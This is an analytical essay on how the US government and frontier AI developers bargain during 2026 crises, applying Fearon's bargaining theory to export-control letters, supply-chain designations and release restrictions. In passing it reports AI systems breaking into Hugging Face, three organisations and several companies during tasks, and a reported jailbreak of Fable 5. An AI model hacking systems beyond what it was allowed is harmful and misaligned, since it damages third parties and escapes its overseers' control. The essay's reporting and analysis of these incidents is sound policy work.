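# Bargaining between governments and frontier AI developers in crises, and the risk of deployment races

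## The parties, what each controls and what they bargain over

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments want to use these models, keep them from adversaries, and learn what the models can do before anyone uses them to cause harm. The companies want to win customers before their competitors do. Neither side can get everything it wants alone, so they bargain over who may use a model, for what purposes, when it is released and what its developer must disclose. They usually do this through contracts, testing agreements and slow legislation, but in 2026 they did a good deal of it in emergencies.

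The developers were also competing with one another throughout. In a deployment race, developers release models or put them to use sooner, or with less testing, than they would if their rivals were not about to do the same. The race and the bargaining affect each other, because a company that agrees to wait for a government test may give its rivals time to catch up or get ahead.

### The developers

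Five American companies matter most: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude and the top-of-the-range Mythos and Fable models; Google, with Gemini; Meta, with Muse; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, with Grok. Some lists differ slightly; Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* includes Microsoft among the five major developers and omits Meta. China also has leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but most of the public evidence about bargaining comes from the United States.

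Developers release new models so often that an agreement about one model soon becomes outdated. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic were arguing over Fable 5. By November, as the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, OpenAI had two new models in its GPT-6.2 series, and Google had two more of its own. If a court takes six months over a dispute, the model that started it will probably no longer be the newest when the court rules.

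Nvidia sells most frontier developers their chips, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out the data centres in which the models run. Cloud companies can also give governments information about developers' models. According to the Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, public reporting suggests that AWS alerted US officials to a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

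### The public bodies

In the United States, three parts of the executive branch do most of the bargaining.

- The White House sets the general line. Since October 2026 it has had a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). As Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes it, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, and it has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, on standards for advanced models and on the possible costs of regulating too much.
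- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys models and uses them. It can also exclude a supplier through a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that the supplier endangers government systems.
- The Commerce Department contains two offices with very different jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the rules under which a product may not reach certain people or countries without a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.

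CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and still has no permanent basis in law. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of that year's agreements use the older name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three of its senior officials will work under the White House science and cyber directors. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model therefore now comes close to giving it to the White House. Critics interviewed for Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* worry that politics will colour the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more influence and money.

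Abroad, the UK AI Security Institute does similar testing, also by agreement. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it can require documents and incident reports by law.

### What they bargain over

Access for the state's own use comes first because it is the reason national security agencies take part in the bargaining. They want the best models running inside their own secure networks, on conditions they can shape. Anthropic had put Claude into classified environments before its quarrel with the Pentagon began, and according to reports in early June, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Developers want the sale, and they also want the government's goodwill because they need its help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, as The Cairo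 Review points out.

The developer controls the model's weights (its trained parameters) and employs the staff who know how to change them. Delivering the model does not entirely end that control. In the litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

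The parties also bargain over limits on that use. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and that Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A military customer can argue that the law already sets the limits and that a vendor should not add a veto, while a developer can argue that it knows best where its model is unreliable and that it has its own values to uphold. Both sides have some control over how the model is used. The developer writes the terms of use and trains the model to refuse certain requests, but the government knows what it is doing with the model, and in classified work the developer may have no way to check.

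Developers take different positions on government authority. As the Chinese technology site Huxiu interprets them in *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), OpenAI accepts the government as the final authority and objects only to a permanent approval system, while Anthropic insists on keeping the final say over how its models may be used.

Releasing a model means making it available outside the developer, to chosen partners or to everyone, so the parties can bargain over who gets it as well as when. Officials want to examine a model first and to be able to delay its release or limit access to it. Developers want to release early and widely, because training is very expensive and, as Huxiu notes, most of the commercial return comes just after launch. The developer decides on release, and US law does not require a licence for it. Trump's executive order of June 2026 avoided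 licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process through which the government can see a model before release.

In practice, access was more restricted than the order required. By late June OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to certain network defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Huxiu calls this a de facto licensing system, while the Cairo Review calls it the beginnings of an informal review before release. The milder description fits better, since the White House kept the formal rules voluntary even after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House completed in early August for testing hacking abilities is not binding.

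The last thing the parties bargain over is information, including information about capabilities, which reaches the government mainly through CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models could do if misused, and some of the testing takes place in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In return, developers want confidentiality and some influence over how officials interpret the results.

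Information about incidents is harder to get, because the records sit on the developer's own systems. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes both cases, along with the Australian prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government about an intrusion into a health statistics portal. Governments want to be told immediately, while developers want time to investigate and some control over the publicity. In October the White House declared that companies must report and remedy such incidents, but its statement named no penalty for failing to do so, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident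 reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), which relayed reporting by Axios.

Governments also withhold information from developers. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and when officials restricted Fable 5, they gave no details of the jailbreak that worried them. The developers also know little about each other. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

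### What makes a crisis

A crisis begins when one side concludes that a decision about a model cannot wait for the ordinary procedure. Two kinds of cause recur.

One kind of crisis is a security incident, in which a model, or somebody misusing it, does damage or is found to be capable of it. In July, for example, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 is another example, although the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

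The other is geopolitical pressure, when something a rival state has done, or may be about to do, changes what a government thinks it needs. The Cairo Review's examples are a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole in controls on computing power abroad, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military or intelligence systems. Often no single event causes the pressure. The US government says on the front page of its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race and intends to win it, and officials who believe this feel that pressure in every negotiation.

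After an incident, officials tend to want a model held back or limited to fewer users, whereas a rival's advance gives them reason to want it sooner for their own agencies and to keep foreigners from using it. The June restrictions on Anthropic combined elements of both. The government was responding to a reported jailbreak, but it used export-control powers to restrict access by foreign nationals, including those working inside the United States.

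In routine procurement, an agency states what it needs, suppliers make offers, and if the talks fail, each side goes elsewhere. Routine regulation applies to a whole class of companies and gives them notice, a chance to comment and a date when the rules take effect. In a crisis, the government singles out one company or even one model, has only days or hours, and often acts on facts that only one side can check. There may also be no agreed procedure. The Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 affair describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising one. These conditions also change the bargaining range, which is the set of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal.

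The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits neither kind neatly. It started as a contract negotiation, without an incident, and became a crisis when the Pentagon used a security power. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the decision came before the reasons for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination. However, the court had already found "ample support" for the designation.

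### Why the state depends on private firms

Frontier AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons, but the US government controlled the development of those weapons itself. It spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, owned the plants, and hired companies such as DuPont to build and run them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then reserved ownership of fissile material to the state. Contractors did much of the work, but they had no weapons of their own to withhold if they disliked how the government meant to use them.

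Frontier AI companies own their product and raise money from investors and from customers who are mostly not governments. Anthropic went to the stock market for more in November 2026. Federal sums are small compared with what is at stake. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). CAISI, which tests models for the federal government, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press' reckoning. That is one-twentieth of the value of the Pentagon contract. A government in this position lacks the hold that a sole customer has over its supplier, and it has few experts of its own to check what the supplier tells it.

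A government could in principle take over a developer. The Cairo Review considers this unlikely without a drastic jump in capability, because a seizure would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It predicts an arrangement closer to the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency. Ownership would also give a government less control over AI than it gave over nuclear technology in 1946, because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, while high-end AI capabilities can appear within months in smaller, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

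### The main episodes of 2026

The administration has recently tried to formalize its dealings with the companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first deadlines under the accord fall on 31 December (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

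| Date | Episode | Object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Limits on use | MeriTalk |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Information | Edwards |
| June | Trump signs the order creating a voluntary 30-day route for pre-release access | Release | The Cairo Review |
| June | The US government restricts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release | Huxiu |
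| By 27 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it has given to the government | Release | Huxiu |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its AI system broke into Hugging Face | Information | Associated Press |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins at three organisations | Information | Associated Press |
| By 4 August | The White House completes its voluntary tests of hacking ability | Information | Stanciuc |
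| August | A federal court in California rules one designation of Anthropic unlawful | Limits on use | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation | Limits on use | Press Rundown |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns | Release | Associated Press |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the voluntary accord | Information | Mascellino |
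| 9 October | The White House declares incident reporting mandatory | Information | Aydogan |
| 3 December | Officials and signatories set dates for carrying out the accord | Information | CNA |

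## How a crisis moves and narrows the range of acceptable deals

When a government and a developer cannot agree, the government can restrict the model, exclude the developer from contracts or take it to court. The developer can sue, stall or accept the loss. Whoever wins, both sides lose money, time and goodwill in the fight. They could avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand on something close to the likely result, so it is puzzling that talks ever break down.

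*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when fighting harms both sides and they could bargain instead. Fearon's answer applies fairly well to governments and companies, and he noted himself that economists explain lawsuits in much the same way.

### The basic model

Suppose a government demands something of a developer, such as allowing every lawful use of a model or delaying its release. Let x be the share of this demand that the developer concedes, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If the talks fail, the government tries to impose the whole demand. It succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The attempt reduces the government's payoff by c_G and the developer's by c_D, whoever wins.

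These assumptions fix each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. For the government, a fight is worth p − c_G on average, so it will accept any x above that. The developer keeps 1 − x under a deal. In a fight it keeps everything with probability 1 − p and pays c_D, which comes to 1 − p − c_D. It prefers the deal as long as

1 − x > 1 − p − c_D, which is the same as x < p + c_D.

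The bargaining range therefore runs from p − c_G to p + c_D, and its width is c_G + c_D, the combined cost of the fight. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can instead fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

A stronger government has a higher p, which moves the whole range of acceptable deals in its favour but does not close it. This is why Baliga and Sjostrom say that the balance of power cannot by itself explain a war. Similarly, the government's strength explains why a developer gives up a lot, but not why the two fail to agree.

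The result assumes that the parties can divide the issue finely and that neither seeks risk. If they dislike risk, the range is wider than the formula suggests. The model also treats each party as a single actor with one set of aims, which is a doubtful description of an AI company.

Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake. If a lawsuit would bring the government the same expense and embarrassment in June as in March, but the government now cares three times as much about the issue, c_G has fallen to a third of its old value. This is one way a crisis can narrow the range of acceptable deals even when the dollar cost of fighting has not fallen.

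### What a crisis does to the numbers

The figures below are invented, but they show how the range can change.

| Situation | p | c_G | c_D | Least the government accepts | Most the developer accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Crisis | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1 |

In calm times the government would probably lose a fight with the developer, and the fight would harm it a lot relative to the importance of the issue. On average it would gain nothing by fighting, so it will accept whatever the developer offers. A compromise at 0.3 is acceptable to both sides.

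A crisis, such as a model breaking into someone's network or a rival state making a sudden advance, changes all three values. Officials can now invoke security powers, and judges and the public are more likely to back them, so p rises. The issue matters more to the government, so c_G falls. The developer stands to lose customers and perhaps its newest product, so c_D rises. The government now expects 0.7 from imposing its demand, so it has no reason to accept 0.3. It would also refuse 0.5, the most the developer would have conceded before the crisis.

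The two ranges in the table do not overlap, so no deal that both sides would accept in calm times is still acceptable to both in the crisis. The crisis range is also narrower, but only because the developer cannot concede more than the whole demand. The costs add up to 0.5 in both rows. In the crisis, the developer would give up the whole demand and a further 0.2 of something else to avoid the fight. If the two sides add another issue to the talks, such as faster incident reporting, they can recover some of the lost range.

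The bargaining model assumes that a government that wins gets what it asked for, a simplification that matters a great deal for AI. Barring a company from federal contracts does not give the government the company's AI model on the government's terms. The government succeeds only if the pressure makes the company give in or a competitor supplies something as good. If neither is likely, p is lower than the government's formal powers suggest.

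### Public vows

Suppose the developer's chief executive has publicly vowed that the company will never go beyond 0.6. In calm times the vow makes no difference, because the company would not have gone beyond 0.5 anyway. In the crisis the government wants at least 0.7, so if the company cannot break its word, no deal is possible.

The vow binds through an audience cost, the price a leader pays with voters, staff, customers or investors for backing down from a public position. The model gives the size that this cost must have to block a deal. Conceding 0.7 leaves the developer with 0.3, while a fight is worth −0.2 to it. The developer will therefore still take the deal unless breaking the vow costs it more than 0.5, or half the value of everything in dispute. (This assumes that its audience punishes it for giving in, but not for losing a fight.)

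A smaller audience cost can help the company. If breaking the vow carries an audience cost of 0.3, the developer will concede at most 0.9, and the government can no longer hope to get everything. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point famous. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled coming to see that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who really cannot give way leaves the other side to choose between conceding and having no deal.

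The developer has to choose its vow before it knows how severe the crisis will be, and the penalty for breaking the vow may change over time. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the penalty for backing down increases as a public confrontation goes on. A vow that carried a penalty of 0.3 in the first week would have strengthened the developer's bargaining position, but a month later the penalty might be 0.6 and block every deal. Officials can trap themselves in the same way by announcing that they will accept only full compliance.

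In Fearon's model, this danger also makes threats informative, because a leader who does not intend to fight has reason to avoid a position that would be damaging to abandon. But *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager, 2011) points out that a threat is much less credible if the leader would lose more support by fighting than by backing down. This applies to a developer whose staff admire its principles but whose customers dread a long dispute with the government, so officials may reasonably doubt its vow.

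Political scientists also disagree about how often audience costs decide real crises. Voters may care more about the policy itself than about whether a leader kept his word. Even so, according to the statistical estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, because they also discourage opponents from starting disputes. A developer's firm public limit may likewise prevent a dispute, because officials who know that the developer cannot yield on a point may never raise it.

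*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and in Vietnam, which he used as illustrations, because he saw it through microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War. Assuming that a company's public principles are a bargaining tactic would be a similar mistake. Some companies may mean them, and then the limit of 0.6 holds whether or not anyone is watching.

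### What each side does not know

Talks can also fail without any vow if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the crisis has raised the government's true chance of winning to 0.8, but the developer still believes it is 0.2. The developer will concede at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the government wants at least 0.7. In Fearon's $100 example, two players who are each certain of victory will both hold out for $80, so no split can satisfy them both.

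Fearon argues that fully rational parties can disagree like this only if they have different information. In a dispute about AI, officials may have intelligence that they cannot share, and they know which powers they are prepared to use. The developer has the records of what its model did and knows how long it could do without government business.

The government and the developer can't reliably avoid a fight by telling each other what they know, because each wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate. A developer that would give in and one that would sue both gain if officials believe they will sue, so the claim alone proves nothing. Fearon gives an example from July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning,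 though sincere, had little effect.

Proving a claim can also harm the side making it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view without revealing how it meant to win, which would have made winning harder. A government that has found a dangerous jailbreak faces a similar choice. If it demonstrates the method, it may convince the developer, but it also spreads the method and perhaps exposes its source. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials withheld the details, so Anthropic had to judge the government's case without the central evidence.

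Uncertainty about the other side's costs can lead to a fight even when both sides agree on p. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the tradeoff for the party making the demand, which may win more by demanding more but also runs a greater risk of conflict. For example, at the crisis values of p and c_G, the government may not know whether the developer is dependent on it (c_D = 0.4) or nearly independent (c_D = 0.05).

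- If it demands 0.85, both types accept, and the government gets 0.85 for certain.
- If it demands everything, the dependent developer accepts but the independent one fights. The government gets 1 in one case and 0.7 in the other.

The larger demand is the better bet whenever the government thinks the developer is more likely than not to be dependent. If the government still lost 0.3 by fighting, as in calm times, it would need to be at least 70% sure that the developer was dependent. A government that loses little by fighting will therefore make the larger demand on weaker evidence, and sometimes the developer will fight.

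A developer can make its resolve more believable by doing something that a weaker company would not do. Slantchev distinguishes losses that a party suffers whatever happens from losses that it suffers only if it fails to carry out a threat. Turning down government contracts to reduce dependence brings the first kind of loss, and making a public vow risks the second. Fearon observes that such signals do not remove the risk of a fight and may even increase it.

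### Promises that neither side can rely on

Even when both sides have full information, a commitment problem may prevent a deal they both want, because one side will have reason to break it later and cannot prove that it won't. Between states, this problem arises because no higher authority can enforce agreements. It should be milder between a government and a company, because they have contracts and courts. But a government can change the rules under which it signed, and a court may take months to rule or may defer to a claim of national security.

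Suppose the two sides bargain now and again later, and that a fight now would settle both rounds. The government's chance of winning is 0.3 now, but both sides expect a crisis to raise it to 0.8 by the second round. A fight reduces the developer's payoff by 0.2.

If the developer fights now, it can expect to keep 0.7 in each of the two rounds, minus a one-time loss of 0.2 from the fight, for a total of 1.2. If it makes a deal instead, it can keep at most 1 in the first round, by conceding nothing. In the second round the government will be strong enough to demand everything, and the developer will do no better by resisting. A deal therefore gives the developer at most 1 in total, so it fights now. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the government 0.3 in each round. The developer would get 1.4 in total, and the government would get 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it gets from a fight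 now. But the government cannot commit to asking for so little once it can get more.

In Fearon's full version the rounds go on for ever. Put in the terms used here, the developer fights early when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_D(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the government's chances now and later, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each side gives to the next round compared with the present one. A developer that expects its position to weaken thus has a reason to seek a court ruling while times are calm. The logic also works the other way round. If officials expect a developer to become indispensable as its models improve, they have a reason to settle who is in charge before that happens.

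A concession can itself shift bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A developer may fear the same if officials ask for a copy of its model's weights. Once officials have the copy, they need the company less in every later dispute, and the company cannot take it back. But Fearon argues that a concession of this kind leads to a fight only if even the smallest possible step shifts power a great deal. A developer can expand access to a model through its own servers in small steps, which makes such access easier to trade than the weights.

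The last commitment problem arises when moving first gives an advantage. Let p_f be the government's chance of success if it acts before the developer does, and p_s its chance if the developer acts first. A deal can hold only if neither side would gain by acting first, which narrows the range of acceptable deals to the interval from p_f − c_G to p_s + c_D. With the crisis costs from the table, p_f = 0.9 and p_s = 0.6 give a range of 0.8 to 1. If p_s falls to 0.3, the upper limit drops to 0.7, below the lower limit of 0.8, so no deal can hold.

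Releasing a model is the obvious example of an advantage from moving first, especially if the model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Officials who fear that a company is about to release such a model have a strong reason to act before negotiating. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes the other bargaining problems harder to solve. That seems right here too, because a developer that released a model to escape a restriction would still have to deal with the government afterwards.

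### Issues that seem impossible to divide

Some demands seem to allow only a yes or no, such as whether a company permits the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. If x can only be 0 or 1, a deal exists only if one of those values lies within the bargaining range. The government will accept getting nothing if p is no higher than c_G, and the developer will concede everything if p + c_D is at least 1. Otherwise they fight, which with the crisis costs from the table happens for any p between 0.1 and 0.6. A fight over an all-or-nothing issue is therefore more likely when the two sides are fairly evenly matched than when either has a clear advantage.

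Fearon thinks few issues are really indivisible, because the parties can usually add money, bring in another issue or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Access to AI models is easier to divide than most things. A developer can allow a use for some customers, for a trial period or only under human supervision. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 already fell between full release and a ban.

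When parties reject such splits, the obstacle is usually something other than indivisibility. Powell (2006) argues that apparent indivisibility is really a commitment problem. For example, a developer might accept autonomous weapons in one narrow role if it could be sure that the role would stay narrow. Principle may be a separate obstacle, because someone who thinks a use is wrong may not think it half as wrong when it happens half as often. The model has no good way to represent that.

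### Deadlines

A deadline changes the split before it threatens the deal. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let δ_G be what the government thinks a deal in the next round is worth compared with the same deal now, and δ_D the same for the developer. If the government makes the first offer, its share is

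(1 − δ_D) / (1 − δ_G δ_D).

If both sides are patient (δ = 0.9 for each), the government gets about 53%. If delay halves the value of a deal to the developer (δ_D = 0.5) while the government remains patient, the government gets about 91%. If those two values are swapped, so that the government is less patient than the developer, it gets about 18%.

Since developers want to release early, officials can often get better terms by delaying. In a security emergency, officials can be the ones under time pressure if they believe an attack is coming and need the developer's engineers to stop it.

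In Rubinstein's model, the two sides always agree at once because each knows exactly how impatient the other is. Deadlines cause failures when the sides lack that knowledge. Negotiators learn about each other by seeing which offers the other side turns down, and a deadline of a few hours leaves time for perhaps one offer. In the example of the two types of developer, a government with several weeks could start with a high demand and lower it after a refusal, but a government with one evening has to choose a single figure and accept the answer.

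### When a crisis makes agreement easier

There is a serious case that crises instead open up room for agreement. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international rules for AI may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who could normally block them. This opportunity does not last, because people's attention shifts and established interests regain their influence.

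Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Governments then adopted stricter capital rules and created a new international supervisory body, the Financial Stability Board. COVID-19 is their counter-example. It was at least as urgent, but governments argued about its origin, treated expert advice as partisan, competed for vaccines and created few lasting international arrangements.

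In the model, this argument means that a crisis increases what both sides would lose if bargaining failed. Suppose that p rises to 0.8 and c_D to 0.4, as before, but that c_G also rises to 0.4 because the government needs the developer's help to contain the damage. The range then runs from 0.4 to 1, which is wider than in calm times. The two views therefore disagree about c_G. With the other crisis figures unchanged, the range is wider than in calm times if the crisis has increased what the government would lose by imposing its will, and narrower if the crisis has reduced it.

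If a government only wants to stop people using a model, it can do so without the developer's cooperation. If it wants to find out why an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems and whether copies are still running, it needs the people who built the agent. That need can make agreement easier, but even then the old compromise at 0.3 falls outside the range of acceptable deals, and the developer may have to concede more.

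The Chatham House evidence concerns coordination among many states, so it applies only in part to a government bargaining with one company. The harm from the 2008 financial crisis was widely shared, whereas an incident at one developer may benefit its competitors, who have little reason to help. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but seldom create new ones from nothing. The United States was in a weak position in this respect in 2026, as the improvised handling of Fable 5 showed.

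### What the cases should show

The model cannot forecast a single dispute with much confidence. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If the model is useful, some patterns should still appear across several disputes.

1. Terms should rise and fall with the crisis. At its height, officials should refuse compromises that they would have accepted a few months earlier. Once it has passed, developers should try to escape what they conceded, because a deal at 0.8 lies well outside the calm-time range of 0 to 0.5.
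2. Officials should settle sooner, and for less, when they need the developer's help to repair the damage than when a simple ban would meet their needs.
3. Under similar demands, developers with firm public limits should end up in open fights more often than developers that have kept their position vague. If officials instead avoid making such demands of them, the vows are working as a deterrent.
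4. Talks should stall over facts that only one side can check, and should resume after a court ruling or a joint test has given both sides the same information.

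## The powers each side can use against the other

Each side's outside option depends on what it can do to the other if the talks fail. Government powers differ in what officials must establish before using them, how fast they work, how narrowly officials can target them, who can overrule them, and what the government itself loses by using them. Developers have fewer formal powers, but they control things that a government cannot easily replace.

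### Export-control letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once because BIS does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

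The letter that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from listed countries such as Russia and China, although the letter covered all foreign nationals. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Commerce also has to show that something is being exported. A model's weights clearly count as technology, but ordinary users never receive them. Its answers might count if they contain information needed for a cyberweapon, but the letter restricted access to the models as such, without singling out any answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access is an export. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its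 rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible. BIS has since claimed more authority over remote use through a November rule on foreign companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. The November rule concerns chips, but if it survives in court, Commerce will probably find it easier to defend controls on remote access to models.

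In principle, officials can use a letter to restrict a single buyer's access. The June letter covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. A later letter exempted named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

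BIS once had a much more precise tool, a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*).

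No published standard has replaced it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says officials could test whether a model gives an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. The second test is easier to apply and catches far more models. Hoefer accepts that there is a serious case for it, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

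Courts have limited power to review these letters, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rules on challenging agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued 11 days after the June letter, arguing among other things that the models' outputs are protected informational material.

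The letters take little effort to send, but they can harm the government's interests later. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls lead buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before launch. If clearance doesn't protect developers, they have less reason to submit models for voluntary testing.

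Threatening to send a letter has fewer drawbacks for the government than sending one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route for pre-release access. In *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes how vague US sanctions rules led foreign banks to turn away customers the rules may not have covered. Developers could become equally cautious without receiving any order.

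### Cancelled contracts and supply-chain designations

An agency can stop buying from a developer. Standard federal contracts let the government terminate them for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier recovers its costs and a fair profit on the work done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. It can challenge the decision before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, but it usually has to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Cancellation takes days and affects one contract. But the government loses the product, and the threat is weak against a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

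A supply-chain-risk designation goes further because it also restricts what other contractors may use in their government work. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, 10 USC 3252 and 41 USC 4713 (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, even in good faith.

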